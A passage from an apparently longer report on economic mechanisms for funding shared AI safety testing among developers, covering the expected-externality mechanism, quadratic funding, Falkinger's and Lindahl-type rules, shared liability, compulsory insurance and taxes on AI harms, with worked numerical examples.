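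### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

An operator can balance the budget exactly if members hold the same beliefs about each other. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, developed a rule for doing this in the 1970s, usually called the expected-externality mechanism. Each member receives a payment equal to the average benefit its report would bring the others, given the shared beliefs about their values. The other members split the cost of this payment equally.

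Suppose everyone believes that each developer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and that one developer's value gives no information about another's. Members first pay equal cost shares of 10. If Developer 2 reports 12, the operator builds the facility when the other two values add up to at least 18. Averaged over all the values the other two might have, their combined gain after cost shares is 3.24, so Developer 2 receives that amount.

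| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost share | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Receives: average benefit to the others | 2.81 | 3.24 | 1.67 | 7.72 |
| Pays: half of what the other two receive | 2.45 | 2.24 | 3.03 | 7.72 |
| Total payment | 9.64 | 9.00 | 11.36 | 30 |
| Net benefit | −4.64 | 3.00 | 8.64 | 7 |

A member's report affects the decision and what the member receives, but not what it pays towards the amounts the others receive. The member's expected gain therefore rises and falls with the group's, and reporting honestly is its best choice as long as the others are honest too. The payments add up to 30 whatever the members report.

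Members have to share beliefs, and the operator has to write them into the rule. Developers who know each other well might agree on rough beliefs, but these could soon be out of date. If Developer 3 heard that a rival had cancelled a launch, it would no longer believe the figures in the rule and might gain by misreporting.

Developer 1 also loses 4.64 compared with no facility, almost as much as under the Clarke tax. A developer with a value of 0 would expect to lose 2.3 before it knew the others' reports. A consortium could avoid this by having members commit before they know their own values. At that point each of the three developers would expect to gain about 1.35 and would have reason to join. They would need a contract that stopped members from leaving once they learned that their value was low.

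### When members can refuse

If members already know their own values and can refuse to take part, no rule solves the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for one buyer and one seller. Their proof assumes that each side knows only its own value, that the two values are independent, and that the ranges of possible values overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no rule can produce every worthwhile trade while also keeping both sides honest, using no outside money and leaving neither side expecting to be worse off than without trade. Xi and Xie note that the result extends directly to public goods such as the facility.

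The proof relies on a member's ability to pretend to have a lower value. To keep members honest, the rule must let a member's expected gain rise with its value, at a rate equal to the chance that the operator builds the facility. The efficient decision therefore fixes how much more a member with a high value must gain than one with the lowest possible value. A member with the lowest value must at least break even, or it would refuse to join. Under the threshold rule it exactly breaks even, so no other efficient rule that members would willingly join has a smaller expected deficit. But the threshold rule collects less than 30 whenever the total value is more than 30 and at least two members value the facility.

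When members' values range from 0 to 20, the average deficit is 6.9, which is more than the average net benefit of 4.1. This deficit also equals the total the operator would have to pay three members with a value of 0, at 2.3 each, to keep them in the expected-externality mechanism.

If no outsider covers the deficit, the consortium has to give up some worthwhile facilities. Xi and Xie credit Güth and Hellwig (1986) with the rule that does best under these limits. In this example, the operator would build only if the reported values added up to at least 40, and each member would pay 40 minus the others' values. Total payments would cover the cost of 30 on average, but the operator would need a reserve because they could range from 0 to 40. It would build in one-sixth of cases, although the facility is worth building in half. With values of 5, 12 and 20, which add up to 37, it would not build.

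The table shows averages over all the values the developers might have, including cases in which the operator does not build.

| Rule | Operator's average balance | Members' average joint net benefit | Can a member lose compared with no facility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares plus Clarke tax | Surplus of 1.9 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Expected-externality mechanism | 0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Threshold rule | Deficit of 6.9 | 10.9 | No |
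| Build only if values reach 40 | 0 | 2.5 | No |

The Clarke tax uses up almost half of the possible benefit. Members with a real right to refuse do slightly better than under the Clarke tax by building less often.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to groups as small as two, so it also covers a consortium of three to six. But it assumes real doubt about whether the facility is worth building, and developers who know each other well may have little. If everyone knew that three members' values were at least 4, 10 and 17, the operator could charge them 4, 10 and 16 and cover the cost of 30 without asking them to report their values. Knowing only that the total is above 30 would not be enough, because each member could still claim that the facility was worth little to it and more to the others.

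All the aims are also achievable if members' values are correlated and the operator knows exactly how, according to a 2008 result by Kosenok and Severinov that Xi and Xie cite. Developers' values for a test facility probably are correlated, since they all depend on how dangerous the next models turn out to be. But an operator is unlikely to know the correlations precisely enough, and a company might refuse the payments, which would work like bets on what the other members report.

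### Larger groups

The problem can get worse as a group grows. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that if a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's agreement and members' values are private and independent, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the number of members increases.

In a large group, one member's report rarely changes the decision, so a member risks little by understating how much it values the testing. The operator can charge a member more than the lowest value that member might place on the testing only to the extent that the member's report affects the decision. Xi and Xie show that the most that members will pay in total grows with the square root of their number. Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies when the cost grows in proportion to membership and so eventually exceeds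 those payments. Martin Hellwig showed in 2003 that the problem disappears in very large groups if the cost stays fixed.

These theorems describe what happens in the limit, but the same method gives figures for small groups. In each row below, the operator uses the best rule that covers the cost on average and that members would willingly join.

| Members | Cost | Possible values | Worth building | Operator builds | Benefit kept |
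|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0 to 20 | 50% | 17% | 62% |
| 6 | 60 | 0 to 20 | 50% | 4% | 21% |
| 6 | 30 | 0 to 20 | 98% | 35% | 53% |
| 3 | 30 | 8 to 20 | 98% | 70% | 88% |

If the cost doubles along with the membership, six developers almost never build, so most of the loss already occurs at a size a real consortium might reach. If the cost stays at 30, six developers keep a smaller share of the possible benefit than three do, but the benefit is much larger. They would jointly gain about 16 on average, compared with 2.5 for three. A consortium should therefore welcome new members if the facility's cost is mostly fixed, and be more careful if each member needs its own secure rooms and staff.

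The last row shows how much it helps members to know more about each other. Three developers who know that every value is at least 8 keep 88% of the possible benefit. If they knew that every value was at least 10, they could each pay 10, and nobody would have a reason to refuse.

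## Raising money for test suites that every member can use

The facility in the last example was all or nothing, but a shared test suite can be small or large. With more money, an operator can commission more threat models, harder tasks and more realistic test environments. Members must therefore decide how much to spend as well as who pays.

### Voluntary giving

Suppose, with invented figures, that a suite costing G is worth 8√G to each of three identical members. Each extra unit of money spent on the suite then adds about 4/√G to its value for each member, so each addition is worth less than the one before.

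A member that gives voluntarily pays the full cost of an addition and counts only its own benefit. It stops giving when

4/√G = 1

so the suite gets 16. For the group, an addition is worthwhile as long as the three members' combined benefit is larger than the cost. The best suite therefore satisfies

3 × 4/√G = 1

which gives G = 144, nine times as much. The joint net benefit is 80 with the smaller suite and 144 with the larger one.

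Voluntary giving also doesn't determine who pays the 16. If one member pays it all, that member gets a net benefit of 16 while the other two get 32 each, so each of the three may wait for another to pay.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proves that voluntary giving falls short in this way whenever several contributors benefit and returns are diminishing. The shortfall grows with the number of members. With six identical members, the best suite would cost 576, but members would still contribute only 16 in total, because each would weigh its own benefit against the full cost.

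### Rewards for giving more than the others

Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposed a simple correction. Each member chooses how much to give, and the operator then pays it a reward:

β × (its own gift − the average of the others' gifts)

If the member gave less than the others' average, the reward is negative, so the member pays a charge. A member that gives one more unit gets β of it back, so the unit costs it only 1 − β. With β = ⅔, each member stops giving when 4/√G = ⅓, and the suite reaches G = 144.

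The rewards and charges add up to zero whatever the members give. Suppose the rate is two-thirds and three members give 30, 60 and 54. The first pays a charge of 18, and the other two receive 12 and 6, so each ends up paying 48. At this rate, three members always split the total equally, so the rule amounts to equal dues with a total that any member can raise by giving more.

The right rate for identical members is 1 − 1/N, so the operator needs to know only how many members there are. But Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004) point out in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* that this rate is right only if every member contributes in equilibrium. That condition can easily fail when members are unequal.

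Suppose the suite is worth 4√G to Developer 1, 8√G to Developer 2 and 12√G to Developer 3. The best suite still costs 144. With a rate of two-thirds, Developer 3 keeps giving until 6/√G = ⅓, which takes the suite to 324. Developers 1 and 2 give nothing, and each pays a charge of 108. The suite is worth 72 to Developer 1, so it is 36 worse off than with no suite. The joint net benefit is 108, the same as under voluntary giving, where Developer 3 alone would buy a suite costing 36.

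A rate of one-half would bring the suite back to 144 and leave all three developers better off than with no suite. But to choose that rate, the operator would have to know that Developer 3 accounts for half of the total value.

Members also need a reason to stay. If one of three identical members left, the other two would use a rate of one-half and pay for a suite of 64. The developer that left would give up a net benefit of 48 as a member. It would get a benefit of 64 if it could still use the suite and zero if the others could keep it out. Falkinger's rule therefore works better for a suite that members keep to themselves than for one they publish.

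### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues proposed a rule under which an outside pool adds to members' contributions. If three members contribute c₁, c₂ and c₃, the suite receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃)²

A suite with one contributor receives only that member's contribution. When several members contribute, the formula gives the suite more than the sum of their contributions, and the pool pays the difference.

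In the example with identical members, the suite is worth 8√F to each member, which equals 8 × (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃). Each member does best by contributing 16, whatever the others do. The suite then receives (4 + 4 + 4)² = 144, with 48 from members and 96 from the pool.

An ordinary match of two units for every unit given would have the same result here, but quadratic funding does better when members value the suite differently. With values of 4√G, 8√G and 12√G, a two-for-one match leads Developer 3 to contribute until the suite receives 324, as under Falkinger's rule. Under quadratic funding, the developers contribute 4, 16 and 36, and the suite receives (2 + 4 + 6)² = 144. In general, each contributor stops when its value from another unit of funding equals the square root of its contribution divided by the sum of all the square roots. These fractions add up to 1, so the contributors' combined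 value from another unit equals its cost.

A consortium without an outside subsidy would have to raise the 96 itself. Buterin and colleagues first assume that a tax on everyone covers the deficit and that contributors ignore their effect on it. They concede that contributors who take the tax into account will give less. Members of a small consortium would find their effect on the tax hard to ignore. If three identical members split the actual deficit equally, each contributes only 5.76 and the suite receives about 52, which is 36% of the best amount. Even so, the joint net benefit is 121, compared with 80 under voluntary giving, and the budget balances.

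The operator could instead collect dues of 32 from each member in advance. Because the dues would not depend on contributions, members would still give 16 each, and the suite's funding would reach 144. But the operator would have to predict the deficit, which requires knowing roughly what the suite is worth to members before they contribute. If the operator collected only 32 in dues in total, it could use a weaker formula that Buterin and colleagues suggest for limited pools, a weighted average of quadratic funding and plain giving. With equal weights, members would contribute another 32 in total, and the suite would receive 64.

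Quadratic funding may be more useful to a consortium for dividing money among several suites than for raising it. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, uses it this way. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), each Gitcoin round has a fixed list of vetted projects and a fixed pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000. That is less than $300,000, the low end of the range in *Frontier AI Auditing* for the lightest kind of audit. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) studies a version in which the operator pays out only the pool and keeps the contributions, which it can add to the next round's pool. A consortium could collect fixed dues and let members use small contributions to show which suites they want.

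Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, also found problems at Gitcoin. Contributors spread small amounts over many projects, and the matching money ran out early in the rounds. Many contributors also backed each other's projects, which may be a way to extract more from the pool. Suppose two developers each have 10 to spend on their own project, which no one else values. If each puts 5 into its own project and 5 into the other's, each project receives (√5 + √5)² = 20, and the pool pays half. A developer can also gain by posing as two. If one of the three identical members divided its 16 between two subsidiaries, the suite would receive 187 instead of 144, and the pool would pay the whole increase. A consortium could detect sham members more easily than a public website can, but its members would also find it easier to make private deals.

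*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that a government use quadratic funding to match AI developers' contributions to safety research. The matching money would come from mandatory fees that developers pay for government cover against AI disasters. Developers and partner research institutions would suggest projects, developers would contribute to the ones they wanted, and the government would top up each project according to the quadratic funding formula.

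Under this plan, a developer's contribution would not directly raise its own fee, so the developer would have less reason to hold back than a member that shares the actual deficit. Developers would largely fund the pool themselves, but only because the law required them to. Trout wants safeguards against collusion and fraud and calls for more tests of quadratic funding. Pasquini's results are consistent with the theory, as Trout says, but one of the theory's predictions is that contributors can gain by colluding.

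### Personal prices and the rules that find them

The economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that each user of a public good pay its own share of the cost of each unit. Each user says how much of the good it wants at that share, and the shares are right when everyone wants the same amount. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, explain that the result is efficient because each user's share equals the value it gets from the last unit, and the shares add up to the unit's cost.

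Three identical members each have a share of a third and pay 48. The unequal developers have shares of a sixth, a third and a half.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a suite costing 144 | 48 | 96 | 144 | 288 |
| Lindahl share | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Payment | 24 | 48 | 72 | 144 |
| Net benefit | 24 | 48 | 72 | 144 |
| Net benefit under voluntary giving | 24 | 48 | 36 | 108 |

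Developer 3 gains from the change, while the other two do no better than when Developer 3 bought a small suite for everyone. The operator also can't set the shares just by asking developers what the suite is worth to them, because a developer can gain by understating it. If Developer 3 claimed that the suite was worth only 8√G to it, the operator would build a suite of 100 and charge Developer 3 40 of that. Developer 3's net benefit would rise from 72 to 80, and the group's would fall to 140.

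Economists have designed several rules that avoid asking for values directly. Under the Groves-Ledyard scheme described earlier, member i of three pays

G/3 + w × [⅔ × (mᵢ − average of the other two amounts)² − ½ × (difference between the other two amounts)²]

where mᵢ is the amount it names, G is the sum of the three amounts and w is a weight that the operator sets. The squared terms, which penalise departures from the others' average, cancel across the group, so the budget always balances.

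Identical members would each name 48 and pay 48. With w = 1/120, the unequal developers would name 38, 48 and 58, and the suite would again cost 144. They would pay 48.8, 46.3 and 48.8, which add up to 144 before rounding. Developer 1 would pay slightly more than the 48 that the suite is worth to it. The penalties lead members to the right total, but they barely adjust each member's payment to what the suite is worth to that member.

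Mark Walker's rule from 1981 does lead to Lindahl shares. Members again name amounts that add up to the suite's cost, but each member's share depends only on the difference between the other two amounts:

- Developer 1's share = ⅓ + w × (m₃ − m₂)
- Developer 2's share = ⅓ + w × (m₁ − m₃)
- Developer 3's share = ⅓ + w × (m₂ − m₁)

The differences cancel, so the shares always add up to 1 and the budget always balances. No member can change its own share, so each names the amount that brings the suite to the size it wants at that share. With w = 1/36, the equilibrium amounts are 46, 52 and 46. Developers 1 and 3 name the same amount, even though the suite is worth three times as much to Developer 3. Members would probably not find such amounts by intuition.

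In the version of Hal Varian's compensation mechanism that Bracht and colleagues describe, each member first offers to pay part of what the others give, and the members then decide how much to give. If the mechanism is extended to three identical members, each offers to pay a third of every unit the others give. The giver then pays only a third of each unit itself, and the suite reaches 144. A member that offered more would pay more than the extra spending was worth to it, and one that offered less would have to give more itself and would save nothing.

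These offers are all payments from one member to another, so the budget balances in and out of equilibrium. Other versions add penalties, which leave the operator with a surplus unless it can safely return the money. The mechanism is also less coercive than Falkinger's rule, because a member can offer nothing and still be no worse off than under voluntary giving. But to choose a good offer, a member has to predict how the others will respond, so it needs to know roughly what the suite is worth to them.

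### Pledges with a threshold

An assurance contract is simpler. As *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) explains, contributors pledge money, and the project goes ahead only if the pledges reach a set threshold. If they fall short, everyone gets their money back.

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 144 and there are three members, each of which values the suite at 96. Pledges of 48 each form a Nash equilibrium, because a member that cut its pledge would save at most 48 and lose the suite. But there is also an equilibrium in which nobody pledges, since no member would pay 144 alone. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that if members know each other's values and avoid certain implausible choices, only the efficient outcomes remain.

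Members still have to agree on who pledges what. Pledges of 96, 48 and 0 also form an equilibrium, so each member has a reason to hold out for a smaller share. The operator also has to choose the threshold, and pledges, unlike quadratic funding, do not reveal the right size for the suite. At a threshold of 64, members would fund a suite less than half the best size, but at 600 they would fund nothing, because that is more than the suite would be worth to all three together.

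Alexander Tabarrok suggested in 1998 that, if the project fails, the organiser pay a bonus to everyone who pledged. Suppose the operator asks each of the three identical members to pledge 48, and promises to pay 5 to each member that agrees if any other member refuses. A member that expects the other two to agree gains 48 by agreeing. If it expects a refusal, it gains 5 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. Agreeing is therefore a dominant strategy, so all three agree and the operator pays no bonus.

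In Tabarrok's scheme, an entrepreneur guarantees the bonuses and risks having to pay them in return for a profit if the project succeeds. An operator without capital of its own could use deposits from the members instead. At most two members can be owed a bonus, so the deposits must total 10, or 3⅓ from each member. If the pledges fail, the operator pays the bonuses from the deposits and returns the rest in equal parts. Agreeing then leaves a member 3⅓ better off than refusing, instead of 5, because a third of its bonus comes out of its own deposit. Agreeing is still a dominant strategy, and the consortium needs no outside money even when the pledges fail.

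The deposits work only if members pay them before they know whether they will want the suite. The bonus does not make an unwanted suite worth buying. If the suite were worth only 40 to one member, that member would refuse to pledge 48 and would lose its deposit to the others. Another member that expected this refusal might pledge just to collect the bonus.

The table compares the rules in equilibrium. The unequal members are the three developers who value the suite at 4√G, 8√G and 12√G.

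| Rule | Suite, identical members | Suite, unequal members | Outside money, identical members | Is any unequal member worse off than with no suite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving | 16 | 36 | 0 | No |
| Falkinger's rule, rate ⅔ | 144 | 324 | 0 | Yes |
| Quadratic funding, outside pool | 144 | 144 | 96 | No |
| Quadratic funding, members share the deficit | 52 | 56 | 0 | No |
| Groves-Ledyard mechanism | 144 | 144 | 0 | Yes |
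| Walker's rule | 144 | 144 | 0 | No |
| Varian's mechanism, no penalties | 144 | 144 | 0 | No |
| Pledges with a threshold of 144 | 144 or 0 | 144 or 0 | 0 | No |

Walker's and Varian's rules look best in theory, since they fund a test suite of the right size without outside money and leave no member worse off. They do not contradict the theorems about honesty, balance and free choice, because they depend on members reaching a Nash equilibrium, and members may fail to reach one.

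### Laboratory tests

*A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods*, by Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter, reports that Falkinger's rule produced large and immediate gains in experiments across many different settings, and that the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour rather well. In one game, groups of four played with a rate of two-thirds, a little below the efficient rate of three-quarters. The theory predicted that the rule would raise a group's total contributions from 40 to 120.

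Bracht and colleagues compared Falkinger's rule with Varian's mechanism. They put 84 people into pairs, gave each person 50 points per round, and let them divide the points between a private account and a shared one. The efficient total contribution to the shared account was 40 points per pair. Every pair played 20 rounds without either mechanism and then 20 with one of them. Participants never learned who their partner was and earned about £10 on average.

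| | Predicted total | Average, rounds 1–5 | Average, rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (three sets of pairs) | 20 | 35.5 to 36.5 | 23.0 to 25.1 |
| Falkinger's rule, rate 1/3 | 30 | 38.4 | 29.0 |
| Falkinger's rule, rate 9/19 | 38 | 52.2 | 39.0 |
| Varian's mechanism | 40 | 37.1 | 31.7 |

By the last five rounds, contributions under Falkinger's rule were within about one point of the prediction at both rates, although pairs with the higher rate at first gave far more than the efficient amount. Under Varian's mechanism, which participants found harder to understand, contributions moved away from the prediction and ended about a fifth below it. Varian's mechanism had done better in a simpler game that Bracht and colleagues cite, in which two players each chose only whether to cooperate and the mechanism raised cooperation from one-third to two-thirds.

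Part of the early rise in contributions may have come from starting a new game rather than from the rules. Pairs also gave about 36 at the start of the first game, when there was no rule, and then gradually gave less. The last five rounds are therefore better evidence of the rules' effect.

Tests of the Groves-Ledyard mechanism have had less consistent results. Bracht and colleagues describe the results as disappointing, while Van Essen and colleagues cite two studies, one of them by Chen and Plott (1996), in which groups came close to the equilibrium under some settings. The size of the penalty may explain the difference, since related experiments suggest that large penalties help groups converge. A larger w in the formula above would increase the penalty, but it would also make early mistakes more expensive.

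Van Essen and colleagues tested Walker's rule and two later rules that also lead to Lindahl shares. Under Taesung Kim's rule, each member also predicts the final size of the public good and pays a penalty that grows with the square of its error. Under Yan Chen's rule, each member's bill also depends on the others' errors. Students played 40 rounds in groups of three, with nine groups for each rule. The students valued the public good differently, and each knew only their own value. The best result would have given a group a benefit of 243 per round.

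| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the public good, rounds 1–10 | 137 | 134 | 69 |
| Benefit from the public good, rounds 31–40 | 100 | 186 | 189 |
| Average surplus or deficit, rounds 1–10 | 0 | 92 | 2,038 |
| Average surplus or deficit, rounds 31–40 | 0 | 43 | 947 |
| Students worse off than with no public good, rounds 31–40 | 28% | 6% | 43% |

Chen's rule brought the students' requests closest to equilibrium, but it produced surpluses and deficits about four times as large as the greatest possible benefit. An operator with no outside money could not run it. Kim's rule did best overall, since its imbalances averaged about a quarter of the benefit over the last 20 rounds. Walker's rule always balanced the budget, but the students' requests never stabilized under it, and the students got only 26% of the possible benefit in those rounds.

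A consortium should probably pay more attention to the early rounds. The students played 40 rounds in about 90 minutes, but a consortium that set its budget once a year would need 40 years to complete as many. In the first ten rounds, students got about as much benefit under Walker's rule as under Kim's, and Walker's rule produced no budget imbalance. Developers could try to speed up the process by holding practice rounds before committing money, although they might use those rounds to mislead each other.

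The students' behaviour may also be a poor guide to how much companies give. Students without a rule gave more than the theory predicted, perhaps out of goodwill or because they did not fully understand the game. A finance department approving a contribution of several million dollars is less likely to give too much for either reason. Companies also know who the other members are, can negotiate and sign contracts, and can retaliate in other dealings, none of which the experiments allowed. Three similar developers might agree to pay 48 each.

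The good results for Falkinger's rule depend partly on the payoffs the researchers chose. In the game that Bracht and colleagues ran, both members of a pair had the same payoffs, and each point a student kept was worth less than the one before, so theory predicted that everyone would give something to the shared account. The experiment therefore avoided the problem in the example with unequal developers, where one large member decided the size of the suite and the others had to help pay for it. A large company's money does not lose value as the students' points did, at least for sums as small as the cost of a test suite.

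## Rivals and the public who benefit without paying

### When a test helps the other members

The running example has so far left out how one developer's test benefits others. But if Developer 1's testers find a way to get dangerous help from its model, Developers 2 and 3 can check whether the same method works on theirs. They also gain if the test prevents an accident that the public would blame on the whole industry.

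Suppose each test is worth an extra 3.5 to each of the other two members, or 7 in total. A little more testing by developer i now adds value for the group at the rate aᵢ − qᵢ + 7, so at the best plan

aᵢ − qᵢ + 7 = 2Q

Adding the three equations gives 63 − Q = 6Q, so Q = 9 and the developers run 2, 3 and 4 tests. Average-cost pricing still leads to 8.4 tests because members ignore how their tests benefit others, so the rule that caused overuse now leads to slightly too little testing.

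The Pigouvian charge for developer i was Q − qᵢ, the cost its test puts on the others. The operator now has to subtract the benefit:

correction = Q − qᵢ − 7

At the new best plan, the correction is 0 for Developer 1, −1 for Developer 2 and −2 for Developer 3. A negative charge is a reward, so the operator should pay Developers 2 and 3 to test more.

| Rule | Tests | Members' joint net benefit |
|---|---|---|
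| Old charges of 5, 4 and 3, fully refunded | 6 | 85 |
| Average-cost pricing | 8.4 | 94.8 |
| Rewards of 0, 1 and 2, paid for by dues | 9 | 95.5 |

The group would lose about 10 if the operator kept the old charges, but only 0.7 if it did nothing. The right total is exactly 8.4 when a test is worth 5.6 to the others. An operator should therefore have some idea of this benefit before it charges for overuse. If it has none, plain average-cost pricing may be safer.

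The rewards cost 3 + 8 = 11, which members have to raise through dues. With equal dues, Developer 1 would be about 2.5 worse off than under average-cost pricing and Developer 2 about 0.5 worse off. Dues of 1, 3 and 7 would leave all three developers slightly better off. The operator has to set the dues in advance, because dividing the actual cost equally afterwards would weaken the rewards, just as equal refunds weaken a charge.

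An operator that sells tests at a fixed price would not need dues. It would set the price at 11, the marginal cost of 18 minus the benefit of 7, and take in 99 for tests that cost 81. But it would have to fix the refunds in advance too, because each extra test would cost it 7 more than it brought in.

These rewards make sense only if members share what they find. A test with secret results may still prevent an accident, but the other members learn nothing from it. The operator could therefore pay the reward when a member submits a usable report, rather than when the member books the test.

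### What is best for the public

The public also gains from tests. If each test spares people outside the consortium an expected harm of 7, the best plan for society is 3, 4 and 5 tests, or twelve in total. Moving from nine tests to twelve would bring the public another 21, but it would lower the members' joint net benefit by 10.5, from 95.5 to 85, and the public pays them nothing to offset that loss.

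A consortium that balances its budget has no reason to do this, however well its members cooperate. An outside subsidy of a little over 10.5 would persuade them. Without one, they have to be made to pay for the harm, for example through liability, compulsory insurance or taxes.

### Shared liability

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but it can never pay more than it owns. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that this limit leads AI developers to spend too little on safety. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any developer could pay. He proposes a law under which the other leading developers would together pay whatever the responsible one could not. The idea comes from the funds through which American insurers cover claims that an insolvent competitor cannot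 pay.

In an invented example, three developers own 100 each, and one of them has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A test would lower that chance to 0.9%, reducing expected harm by 1. Under ordinary liability, the test saves that developer only 0.1, because it can lose no more than the 100 it owns. Under shared liability, the test also saves the other two 0.1 each. The remaining 0.7 benefits the public, but none of the three developers counts it.

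The developer's own motive is the same in both cases, because it loses its 100 either way, but its rivals now want it to test. In the running example, this would increase the benefit of a test to the other members, and so the reward they should be willing to pay. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, expects developers to share tools for keeping AI systems under control for the same reason, since each tool lowers the risk of everyone who adopts it.

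Shared liability could also make developers more careless if they expected rivals to pay for their mistakes. Friedman's main safeguard is that the others pay nothing until the responsible developer has paid all it can. He notes that this could bankrupt the developer and leave its staff and models with a less careful owner. Alternatively, the others could start paying earlier, but as a loan that the responsible developer has to repay.

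The proposal has two weaknesses for a testing consortium. Friedman wants riskier developers to bear larger shares, and suggests estimating risk from their computing power, model size and AI revenue. None of these falls when a developer tests more, so the formula would favour small developers over careful ones. Friedman also acknowledges that the law would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

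### Compulsory insurance

Under Trout's plan for compulsory government insurance, a developer would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk of a disaster. Because the developer pays before any harm occurs, this could work even for a disaster so large that nobody would be left to pay or collect damages.

The fee is difficult to set. The United States charged nuclear operators for similar cover based on each plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. Trout would instead survey experts and developers about the risks, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method pays respondents more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Answering honestly is then a Nash equilibrium, provided respondents have no other interest in the result.

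Developers also have an interest in giving low estimates, since these reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, and ensuring that most respondents are independent experts. Developers could still agree to understate the risks, so the plan also includes heavy fines for collusion. A consortium would make such an agreement easier to reach, because its members already meet to discuss test results.

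But the plan would also give a consortium more to do. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for any AI system trained with a given amount of computing power. If one developer's tests led to better safeguards across the industry, the estimated risk would fall for everyone who trained a similar model. That developer would get only part of the resulting saving, but consortium members who paid for the tests jointly would get most of it between them.

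A fee on training runs could have side effects. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. For two identical developers, they find that a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

where α is how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When α and β are equal, θ has to be above 1. Below that, the higher price reduces safety work by more than the slower race makes up for. The price in this model applies to safety work too. Trout's fee applies to training runs, so it should do less to discourage testing.

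### Taxes on AI harms

A government could also tax developers directly for the harm their products cause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that this works if developers and society agree about the risks. It can fail if developers are more optimistic than society and only they know how optimistic they are.

Suppose a model would earn its developer 10 in revenue. Society expects the model to cause harm of 12, while the developer expects 6. If the government bills the developer for the actual harm afterwards, the developer expects to pay 6 and releases the model. An advance tax of 12, based on the government's own estimate, would stop the release.

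However, no simple advance tax also leads to the right amount of testing. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can first try its product on a limited number of users and then release or withdraw it. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it values the trial more than society does and involves too many people. To correct this, the government would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, but it cannot just ask what they are, because a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A single tax rate per user can therefore only suit the average developer.

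Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule solves the problem. The regulator decides whether a trial is necessary and how large it may be, then uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. A tax could do the same only if it took away a developer's revenue whenever the developer made the wrong choice, which would effectively be a ban.

Their finding about excessive testing does not directly apply to a consortium. They use one term for trial releases and expert red teaming, and every test in their model exposes the public to some harm. A test in a secure facility exposes the public to much less, so there is less reason to limit it. The two-stage rule could still help a consortium. If developers needed a test result to launch, each test would be worth more to them, and they would pay for more testing themselves. The rule would need a regulator that could judge the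 results well, which is much harder than billing developers.

### Safety that customers pay for

Some of the benefit outside the consortium goes to its members' customers, who might pay for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier decides how much safety data to collect. Each firm then negotiates a fee, adds its own safety data and competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them and the supplier can charge a higher fee.

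The supplier's data helps every firm, but it receives only part of the gain. If firms pay a fixed subscription on top of running costs and also collect some data themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that

supplier's data = φ^(1/(1−ρ)) × the amount that would maximise the industry's profit

where φ is the supplier's share of the gain from each deal and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well its data carries over to the firms' tasks. With both at one-half, the supplier has only a quarter of the best amount. The firms would gain by paying it to collect more, but each negotiates alone, so none does. This is the same problem as with common test suites, one step further along the supply chain.

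Firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product takes customers from rivals. A minimum safety standard can therefore help, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. A consortium of suppliers could also admit its largest customers as paying members, so that their money would not count as an outside subsidy.

Tsoy also finds that moving liability from the firms to the supplier changes nothing, because the supplier passes the cost on through higher fees. This does not contradict Friedman's argument, because Tsoy considers firms that can pay for the harm they cause, while Friedman is concerned with harm that no firm could pay for.

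Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as insults or unqualified legal advice, which become predictably rarer as developers collect more safety data, but it excludes catastrophes. A firm whose chatbot gives bad advice can negotiate a lower fee, but people who might die in an engineered epidemic have no contract with the supplier. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to consumers. When an appendix includes it, the best amount of safety spending can go up or down, because people use safer products more and so suffer more of the accidents that no amount of data prevents. Market pressure may thus support a good deal of routine testing, but it gives little reason to expect enough testing for the most serious risks.

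### When developers stay out or leave

Developers outside the consortium can also benefit without paying. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A testing consortium's stability depends mostly on whether outsiders can use what it pays for.

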